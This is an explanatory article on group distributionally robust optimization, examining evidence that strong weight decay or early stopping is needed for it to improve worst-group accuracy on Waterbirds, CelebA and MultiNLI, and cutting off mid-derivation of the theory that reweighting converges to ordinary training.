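# Strong regularization and early stopping as conditions for group-robust training

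## Groups, worst-group accuracy and models that fit every training example

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a method for training a machine-learning model to do well on whichever group in its data it handles worst. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that a model has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds are in front of water and most of the landbirds are in front of land, so a classifier can score very well by using only the background. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the set and trained a standard image network on it in the ordinary way. On new images, the network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on waterbirds standing on land.

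In slides on the same work, Sagawa and colleagues broke down the network's errors by bird and background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the number of images of each combination.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test error after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 0.4% |
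| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 21% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 40% |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. Weighted by that share, their 40% error rate adds less than half a percentage point to the average error. A network that misclassified every waterbird on land would still have an average accuracy of about 96.6%.

A *group* is a subset of the data defined in advance, usually by pairing a label (waterbird) with an attribute (land background). A *minority group* has few training examples, usually because the main correlation between label and attribute does not hold in it. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in most of the training data but not in every group. The bird's shape and plumage are *core features*, which predict the label in every group.

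*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Average accuracy* is accuracy over all examples, but on Waterbirds it depends on how the groups are weighted, because their proportions differ between the training and test sets. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which gives 97.3%. If every test image counted equally, the error rates in the table would give about 87%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report the plain average over the test set, so their average figures are not directly comparable with the older ones, though the choice of weighting does not affect worst-group accuracy.

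### The three datasets

Most experiments on this subject use the same three datasets, which Sagawa and colleagues divided into groups for their 2019 paper.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. Its makers cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of the labels are wrong. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the 56 images as landbirds on water, but its table appears to swap the two classes.

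CelebA is a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the attribute is gender as the dataset records it. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 training photographs. The test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so classifying one more of them correctly raises accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

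MultiNLI is a text dataset with 206,175 training examples. Each is a pair of sentences, and the model predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values make six groups, and the smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 examples. Negation words are spuriously correlated with contradiction, which is the label for 76% of the pairs that have one. This strong clue occurs in only about 7% of pairs, whereas every picture in Waterbirds has a background.

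Researchers also set aside a *validation set*, which the model never trains on, to choose settings such as how long to train. The Waterbirds validation set is much more balanced than the training set, because half the images in each class of bird have a land background and half have water. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of it, against 1.2% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it this way to compare methods under stable settings, and they warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. At the training set's proportions, the 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and one extra mistake would shift that group's accuracy by seven points. People who split off a random part of their own skewed data face the same problem, so results on Waterbirds make any method that needs careful tuning look better than it would be for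 them.

The datasets are old by the field's standards but still in use. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tests on all three. Waterbirds is still not trivial for large general-purpose models. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% without being trained on the dataset. Qwen3-VL, a newer image and text model, reached 70.6% with a prompt telling it to ignore the background.

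### The group DRO objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a *loss*. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.90 and about 2 when it is 0.14.

Ordinary training minimizes the average of this loss over all $n$ training examples. The technical name is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss, it looks for

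$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Group DRO takes the average loss within each group $g$, which has $n_g$ examples, and minimizes the largest of those averages:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the data. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 2.0 on the minority, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.195 for A and 0.305 for B, so A is better under the ordinary training objective. Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, which is 2.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so B is better under that objective.

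Group distributionally robust optimization takes its name from a wider family of methods that minimize the worst expected loss over a set of distributions the test data might follow. In the group version, that set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group, and the maximum over infinitely many mixtures reduces to the maximum of four or six group losses. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

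Computing the maximum exactly would take a pass through the whole training set before every adjustment of the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and rewriting the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so the solution is the same. Their algorithm then moves $q$ and $\theta$ a little at a time:

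1. Choose a group at random, each with the same chance, and draw one training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), with the step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

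Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and $\eta_q = 0.5$. Idrissi and colleagues use 0.1, but the larger value makes the change in weights easier to see. The first draw is a minority example with a loss of 2.0, so the minority's weight grows by a factor of $\exp(0.5 \times 2.0) \approx 2.72$, from 0.5 to 1.36. Dividing both weights by their new total, 1.86, gives the minority 0.73 and the majority 0.27. The gradient step on this example is then scaled by 0.73.

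The second draw is a majority example with a loss of 0.1. Its factor is $\exp(0.05) \approx 1.05$, which raises the majority weight from 0.269 to 0.283. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.28 and 0.72, close to their previous values, and the gradient step is scaled by 0.28. Over many draws, the weight shifts toward whichever group keeps producing high losses. A loss of zero would not change the weights, since $\exp(0) = 1$.

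The algorithm handles a batch of examples at each step, and a run takes about as long as ordinary training. An earlier version jumped to the single worst group at every iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, so they made the update gradual. They also prove that the worst-group loss of the parameters, averaged over the run, approaches the best achievable, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof assumes a convex loss, which is roughly one shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

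Group DRO is a form of *reweighting*, giving some examples more weight in the loss than others. A simpler form, *importance weighting*, fixes the weights before training, typically at one over the group's share of the data. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would then count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. *Subsampling* instead discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

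### Perfect fit and the generalization gap

A model is *overparameterized* when it has enough parameters to fit every training example. It *interpolates* the data when it does fit them all, with training loss at or near zero. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on new images was about 10%, which is chance.

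When trained on the true labels, the same network also fit every training image, and it classified about 86% of new images correctly. So a model that fits its training data perfectly may or may not predict new data well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use the term "benign interpolation" for cases where a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well. Benign interpolation conflicts with the older statistical intuition that a perfect fit is a sign of overfitting.

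Many different parameter settings fit the same training data perfectly, and they can disagree about new examples. The tendency of a training method to reach one particular solution among them is its *implicit bias*. Theorists understand this best for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate. There, as Holstege and colleagues explain, gradient descent on the logistic loss with no penalty heads toward the *max-margin classifier*, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it is the smallest weight vector $w$ that keeps every example safely on its own side:

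$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

*Regularization* refers to techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. *Weight decay*, which many papers call an $\ell_2$ penalty, adds a penalty on the size of the parameters, $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$, to the loss. In plain gradient descent, this penalty shrinks every parameter at each step by a small fraction that grows with $\lambda$. *Early stopping* ends training before the model fits the training data perfectly, or keeps a copy of the model saved before that point.

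A network can interpolate even when it is trained with regularization. The Waterbirds network from the start of this section fit the training set with weight decay at its usual strength, $\lambda = 0.0001$. This rarely matters much for average accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on randomly cropped images, it interpolated both with and without weight decay, scoring 89.05% on new images with it and 89.31% without.

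The *generalization gap* is the difference between a model's performance on training data and on test data. Sagawa and colleagues measure it separately for each group, rather than once for the whole model as most work does. A group's gap is the expected loss on new examples from that group minus the average loss on its training examples. The gap can also be measured in accuracy. Their ordinarily trained Waterbirds network had 100% training accuracy in every group, so each group's gap equals its test error, which was 0.4 percentage points for landbirds on land and 40 for waterbirds on land.

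A bad result on a group with 56 of the 4,795 training images is not very surprising for a method that minimizes average loss. Group DRO targets the worst group by giving more weight to groups with higher loss, but in networks like this one it often helped that group little until Sagawa and colleagues added heavy weight decay or stopped training early.

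## The case that robust training works only when the model cannot fit everything

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to the training loss reaching zero. The loss on an example is never negative, so an average loss of zero means zero loss on every example, and therefore in every group. A network that fits its training data this well has the lowest possible average and worst-group loss. If ordinary training already finds such a network, group DRO cannot reduce the worst-group training loss any further.

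Real training only gets close to zero, but the argument holds there too. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the training data, $L_g$ its average training loss and $\bar L$ the average over all examples. The overall average is $p_g L_g$ plus the contributions of the other groups, none of which is negative, so

$$L_g \le \frac{\bar L}{p_g}.$$

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 images, so no group's average loss can be more than about 86 times the average loss over all images. When the overall average is 0.0001, the worst-group loss is at most about 0.0086, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct label.

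The algorithm also stalls, because losses this small barely change the group weights. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so even a large group weight produces almost no update to the model.

Such a network can nevertheless do badly on new waterbirds on land. With $\delta_g$ for the group's generalization gap, the quantity that matters in use is

$$\max_g\ (L_g + \delta_g).$$

Group DRO optimizes only $L_g$. Once every $L_g$ is near zero, the worst test loss is the largest gap, which the objective does not include. Earlier researchers rarely ran into this problem because they applied distributionally robust optimization to generative models and small convex ones. Sagawa and colleagues note in their slides that training and test error on the worst group are about the same in such models.

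The proposed remedy is to regularize until the network can no longer fit everything. This should shrink the gaps, since a network that is less able to memorize individual examples has to rely more on patterns that recur. The network must also do worse on some training examples, and which ones depends on the objective.

A hypothetical example using the Waterbirds group sizes illustrates this. A classifier that uses only the background gets 5% of the training images wrong: the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Suppose a classifier that uses only the bird gets 6% wrong in every group, and a heavily regularized network can learn just one of these rules. Minimizing average error favors the background rule (5% versus 6%), while minimizing the worst group's error favors the bird rule (6% versus 100%). If the network can also memorize the 240 exceptions, it can combine them with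 the background rule and have no training error in any group. That solution is optimal under both objectives, but it will still misclassify a new picture of a duck in a forest.

The remedy went against the trend of the time, as researchers were finding that larger networks, trained until they made no errors on the training data, often did better on average.

### The experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea with two standard pretrained networks, ResNet50 for the images and BERT, an early Google language model, for the sentence pairs. For each dataset, they trained the network further, once in the ordinary way and once with group DRO. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

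| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | λ = 0.0001, 300 epochs | λ = 1.0 | 1 epoch |
| CelebA | λ = 0.0001, 50 epochs | λ = 0.1 | 1 epoch |
| MultiNLI | λ = 0, 20 epochs | λ from 0.01 to 10 | 3 epochs |

Under the standard settings, ResNet50 uses light weight decay and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and BERT uses dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both networks still fit the data.

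The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. It has no row for BERT with weight decay, because no value of λ helped there.

| Settings | Dataset | Training, ordinary | Training, group DRO | Test, ordinary | Test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
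| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

CelebA fits the argument best. Under standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both classified nearly every training photograph correctly, and both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. With stronger regularization (λ = 0.1), the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group fell from about 59 points to 3 for ordinary training and 7 for group DRO. Training accuracy on that group was now 40.4% for ordinary training and 93.4% for group DRO. Because accuracy dropped so little between training and test, most of that difference carried over to new photographs.

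The strongest evidence may be that heavy regularization made ordinary training worse. On Waterbirds, the worst-group test accuracy of ordinary training fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with strong weight decay and to 6.7% when training stopped after a single epoch. One would expect this decline if regularization forces a trade-off between groups, because getting a group of 56 images out of 4,795 wrong hardly raises the average loss. If regularization only cured overfitting, it should have helped ordinary training too.

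The early-stopping rows are weaker evidence about the mechanism. After one epoch of group DRO on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.2% on training images and 86.0% on test images, whereas a generalization gap would make training accuracy higher than test accuracy. Perhaps the training figure is an average over an epoch in which the network was still improving. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping is hard to study rigorously, since the group losses have not settled when training ends.

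These comparisons used settings fixed in advance, so ordinary training might have done better with tuned settings. In a further experiment, Sagawa and colleagues tried several strengths of weight decay for the image networks and, for all three datasets, kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They also added importance weighting, which they implemented by sampling training examples from every group equally often. The worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

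| Dataset | Ordinary training | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Tuning improved ordinary training by a few points at most. On the image datasets, importance weighting came close to group DRO, even though group DRO had an extra setting to tune, an allowance for small groups. The 5.6-point difference on CelebA is not large relative to the standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points. The image results therefore support combining regularization with some objective that gives minority groups more weight, but they are only modest evidence that the objective has to be group DRO. On MultiNLI, the choice of objective clearly mattered. Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

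In theory, fixed weights may not be enough to reproduce group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that with a convex loss, under mild conditions, some choice of weights always yields the group DRO solution, but they also give a counterexample for losses that are not convex. A simplified version has two groups and three possible parameter settings. Setting A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, B has losses of 1 and 0, and C has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO chooses C. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted losses are $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so A or B has a lower weighted loss than C whatever the weights. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

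Robust training still improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA when the groups were only approximately right. In a supplementary run with strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for robust training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same weight decay.

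### Results that fit the argument less well

Under standard settings on Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% without it, although both networks had 100% training accuracy in every group. Group DRO should not have helped if a perfect fit leaves it with nothing to change. Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement in worst-group test accuracy in this regime, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI but not of Waterbirds. With 642 test images of waterbirds on land, the standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so the choice of test images cannot explain the difference. Variation between training runs might account for some of it.

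A better explanation is probably that the argument from zero loss is weaker than it seems. The two objectives share the same optimal networks, but there are very many of these, and two training runs need not end at the same one. Early in training, while the losses are still large, group DRO weights the examples differently, which could lead it to another perfect fit with a smaller gap. Predicting where reweighted training ends up requires a separate argument about implicit bias.

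How much of the improvement depends on strong regularization varies by dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% with ordinary training under standard settings to 84.6% with group DRO and strong weight decay. Group DRO had already gained 16.9 of those 24.6 points with standard weight decay, whereas on CelebA it had gained none. The CelebA results alone would suggest that group DRO is useless without strong regularization, but on Waterbirds regularization looks like a helpful extra.

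Strong weight decay did not stop the Waterbirds network from fitting its smallest group either, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. For the group DRO run with λ = 1.0, Sagawa and colleagues report a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 percentage points in this group, against 1.0 in the largest. The smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, the lowest of any group, so its training accuracy was 100%. The roughly 1% of training images that the network got wrong were therefore all in other groups.

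This damages the argument less than it seems to, because a model can reach perfect accuracy without reaching zero loss. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on every training image has 100% accuracy and a loss of about 0.36. Weight decay keeps the parameters small, which tends to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so group DRO can still have losses to compare and gradients to follow. The argument requires the training loss to stay well above zero, and "the model cannot fit everything" is shorthand for that. Someone who monitored only training accuracy on the minority group could easily conclude that the regularization had failed. The gap did shrink, from 23 points under standard settings to 15, though that is a much smaller change than on CelebA.

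The weight decay needed to control overfitting also depends on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues found that λ = 0.1, a thousand times the usual value for ResNet50, was enough on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) independently found the same for Waterbirds. When they trained a network with group DRO at λ = 0.1, its worst-group training accuracy stayed close to 100%, and its worst-group validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs.

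The weight-decay experiments also have a confound. Training became unstable at high λ unless the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was reduced, so Sagawa and colleagues lowered it from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. Smaller steps by themselves slow the fitting of the training data, and no run combined small steps with light weight decay to separate the two effects. The comparison between ordinary training and group DRO is fair because both used the same settings, but it is uncertain how much of the change from standard settings comes from the weight-decay penalty.

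BERT is the clearest exception. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of λ between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than it was with no penalty. The lower values may have been too weak to have much effect. BERT's optimizer, AdamW, shrinks each parameter at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, and the learning rate started at 0.00002 and fell steadily. Leaving aside the gradient updates, three epochs would shrink the parameters by only about 0.2% in total at λ = 0.01, but by about 18% at λ = 1 and 85% at λ = 10, so the higher values should have had an effect.

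The case on MultiNLI therefore depends on early stopping, which here means stopping after three epochs, as BERT's developers recommend. People who fine-tune language models usually stop after a few epochs anyway because average accuracy levels off, so they would have met this condition without knowing about it. The 20-epoch run in this experiment is the unusual one.

The mechanism is also less clear on MultiNLI. After three epochs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points higher than ordinary training's on the training set and 11.7 points higher on the test set. The better training fit therefore accounts for less than half of the test advantage. The rest came from a smaller drop between training and test, 5.6 points for group DRO against 12.6 for ordinary training. These figures are only a rough guide, since the worst group in training may not be the worst group in the test. Still,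 like the 17 points on Waterbirds, they suggest that group DRO can change how well a network generalizes as well as which examples it fits.

A more recent result gives some support for heavy weight decay in a language model. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with their own variant of group DRO. Validation loss was lower in all nine groups with a weight decay of 0.1 than with 0.01.

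### Group DRO on classifiers that have already fit the data

One can test the argument from zero loss directly by taking a network that ordinary training has already brought to a perfect fit, switching to group DRO, and seeing whether anything changes. Delzer and Bender (2026) did something close to this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. To compare several ways of correcting a biased classifier, they started each method, including group DRO, from the same trained network.

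Their conditions were much harsher than those of 2019. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, from random starting weights. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The tasks were these:

- *Squares*: judge whether a small square is dark or bright, when the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
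- *Smiling*: recognize smiles in CelebA photographs, when the spurious feature is how opaque a watermark is.
- *Blond*: recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs, when the spurious feature is gender.
- *Camelyon17*: detect breast cancer in tissue images, when the spurious feature is a color cast that differs between two hospitals.
- *Follicles*: tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones, when the spurious feature is their size.

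The first four came in two versions, one with two minority groups and one with only one. Follicles was larger, with about 1,200 training images, 93 of them in the smallest group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Minority groups | Training, before | Test, before | Test, after group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | two | 100.0 | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares | one | 100.0 | 12.0 | 58.8 |
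| Smiling | two | 12.5 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Smiling | one | 100.0 | 1.0 | 42.7 |
| Blond | two | 100.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| Blond | one | 100.0 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17 | two | 100.0 | 9.2 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17 | one | 100.0 | 42.1 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | natural imbalance | 49.4 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender had expected larger gains from group DRO. One reason they suggest for the modest gains is that the losses were already minimal when it started, so it barely changed the weights. That would fit the argument from zero loss, but it is a conjecture, since they don't report how far the weights moved. Their results also make it doubtful as a general explanation. Worst-group test accuracy rose on eight of the nine datasets, and the five largest gains, between 33 and 49 points, all came from classifiers that had fit every training image in every group. The only decline was in a classifier that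 had not fit its minority groups.

The conjecture is more plausible for Blond. The minority group had 165 test photographs, so the gains there amount to two and four more correct answers. But another explanation from Delzer and Bender, that eight photographs cannot represent the variety within a group, fits this dataset at least as well.

Delzer and Bender used group DRO with heavy weight decay, which is probably why it could change a perfectly fitted network. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that 0.1 generally worked best. At a perfect fit, the gradient of the loss vanishes, but the penalty still shrinks the parameters because its gradient depends only on their size. The losses can then grow again, which gives group DRO differences between groups to act on. This would also explain why training was slow. Validation performance typically peaked after several hundred epochs,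 and some runs took more than a thousand to settle.

On this reading, Delzer and Bender's study is consistent with the claim by Sagawa and colleagues but cannot confirm it. The study includes no group DRO run with the usual weight decay, since even its lowest λ was 100 times the ResNet default. Delzer and Bender also did not continue ordinary training with the same heavy decay, so their results do not separate the effect of the group DRO objective from that of the weight decay.

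The individual figures are also noisy, because with two validation images per minority group, the choice of the best epoch depends partly on chance. Delzer and Bender repeated some runs with group labels they inferred by clustering explanations of the network's decisions. On the version of Smiling with two minority groups, only 20% of the images that this procedure assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Group DRO nevertheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones.

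Another comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating regularization. Delzer and Bender also retrained only the final layer of each network, without weight decay, on a small balanced set. Except on Follicles, this set had 32 images, all from the original training data, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. On Squares with two minority groups, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 4.8%, while group DRO with weight decay reached 50.3%. On Smiling with one minority group, retraining raised it from 1.0% to 1.5%, while group DRO with weight decay reached 42.7%. On Follicles, where the network had misclassified about 18% of the balanced set before retraining, it rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. These results roughly fit the idea that robust training helps only when some training loss remains, although retraining also raised worst-group accuracy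 from 12.0% to 50.0% on Squares with one minority group. The two methods also differ in more than weight decay, since group DRO could adjust every layer and used all the training images.

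## The case that reweighting converges to ordinary training unless regularization is heavy

A line of theoretical work suggests that when group DRO and ordinary training both fit the training data perfectly, group DRO usually won't end at a better network. In the settings that theorists can analyze, long training with almost any weights ends at the same solution as training with equal weights, and the weights affect only how training gets there. This view is more pessimistic than that of Sagawa and colleagues. It covers fixed weights as well as group DRO, and some of its supporters doubt that regularization or early stopping fixes the problem for either method in practice.

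### Importance weights that fade during training

The idea took hold after an experiment that reweighted classes rather than groups. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. They tried 17 weightings of the loss, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starting points for 1,000 epochs and tracked the share of test images that the networks labeled as dogs.

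Early in training, the weights had a large effect on that share. The effect then faded, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights. The effect began to fade long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, so fitting every example does not immediately erase it.

Byrd and Lipton also checked whether networks trained with different weightings agreed on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote of nine networks, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on an image's label. Among networks with the same weighting but different starting points, average agreement was 78%. A huge change in the weighting therefore altered the predictions about as little as a new random start did. The comparison slightly favors their conclusion, because voting removes much of the random variation from the first figure and none from the second.

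The weights may have had little effect because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, which would make the ideal classifier the same whatever the weights. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, and the weights still made little difference by the end of training. In another test, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they weighted one class in both the training loss and the test score. Weighting improved the score early on, but the advantage faded as training continued.

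The same thing happened with BERT when the task was to recognize whether two sentences were paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four.

An $\ell_2$ penalty of 0.001 preserved some of the weights' effect on the cat and dog networks, while dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton saw a practical difficulty here, because the weights are supposed to correct for a known imbalance, but how much they correct now depends on the strength of a penalty that has no obvious connection to it. They knew of no principled way to choose that strength.

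Subsampling had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of one class's training images, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

The one exception was a ResNet with batch normalization, where the importance weights still affected predictions after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the batch normalization, but they could not explain why.

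### Why the weights drop out

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied much of the theory. Let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$: the model's output multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$, so that a positive margin means a correct prediction. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m_i}$. With a weight $w_i$ it becomes

$$w_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log w_i)}.$$

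Weighting an example is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from its margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only about 5.5. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the parameters. This increases all the margins without limit, so the fixed subtraction matters less and less.

Suppose a linear classifier has example A at a distance of 1.0 from its boundary and example B at 1.1, and B has a weight of 256. Each example's margin is its distance multiplied by the length of the parameter vector. At a length of 10, B contributes about 94 times as much to the loss as A. At a length of 100, A contributes about 86 times as much as B. As the length grows, the examples closest to the boundary eventually dominate the loss whatever their weights, and this pushes the boundary toward the max-margin classifier, which doesn't depend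 on the weights.

Xu and colleagues bound how quickly this happens for a linear model on separable data. After $t$ steps, the distance between the model's direction and the max-margin direction is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest margin that a unit-length parameter vector can achieve, and $M$ limits how extreme the weights may be. The vector $p^*$ describes how much each training example contributes to the max-margin solution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from $p^*$. Training therefore converges faster when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights, but the weights do not change the solution it converges to.

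The $\log t$ in the denominator makes convergence very slow. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A theorem about the limit of training may therefore be of little use for predicting how a network behaves after an ordinary length of training.

The weights have a permanent effect if the model cannot separate the data. For example, if a training set contains the same picture twice with opposite labels, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the label with the larger weight a probability of 90%, and further training does not change that. An overparameterized network rarely faces such a conflict, because it can fit different labels to any two pictures that are not identical.

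For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues prove that the margin approaches its maximum as the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, again regardless of how the examples are weighted. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the parameters from growing indefinitely, so the example weights keep their influence. Xu and colleagues warn that this influence may not improve predictions on new data, because regularization also changes the margins, and their bound on test error depends on both the example weights and the margins. Their experiments used small simulated datasets and a network with five hidden units, so they illustrate the theory more than test it.

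### Extending the argument to group DRO

These results do not cover group DRO, which changes its weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) also covers methods with changing weights. It defines *generalized reweighting* as any method that reduces a weighted sum of the training losses at each step, where the weights may change between steps. This includes ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO.

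Their simplest result concerns the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(\text{prediction} - \text{target})^2$, and a linear model $f(x) = \theta^\top x$ with more parameters than training examples. With weights $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)\top} x_i - y_i\right) x_i.$$

Each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the only directions in which the parameters can move are those of the inputs themselves. The parameters therefore always have the form

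$$\theta = \theta^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i,$$

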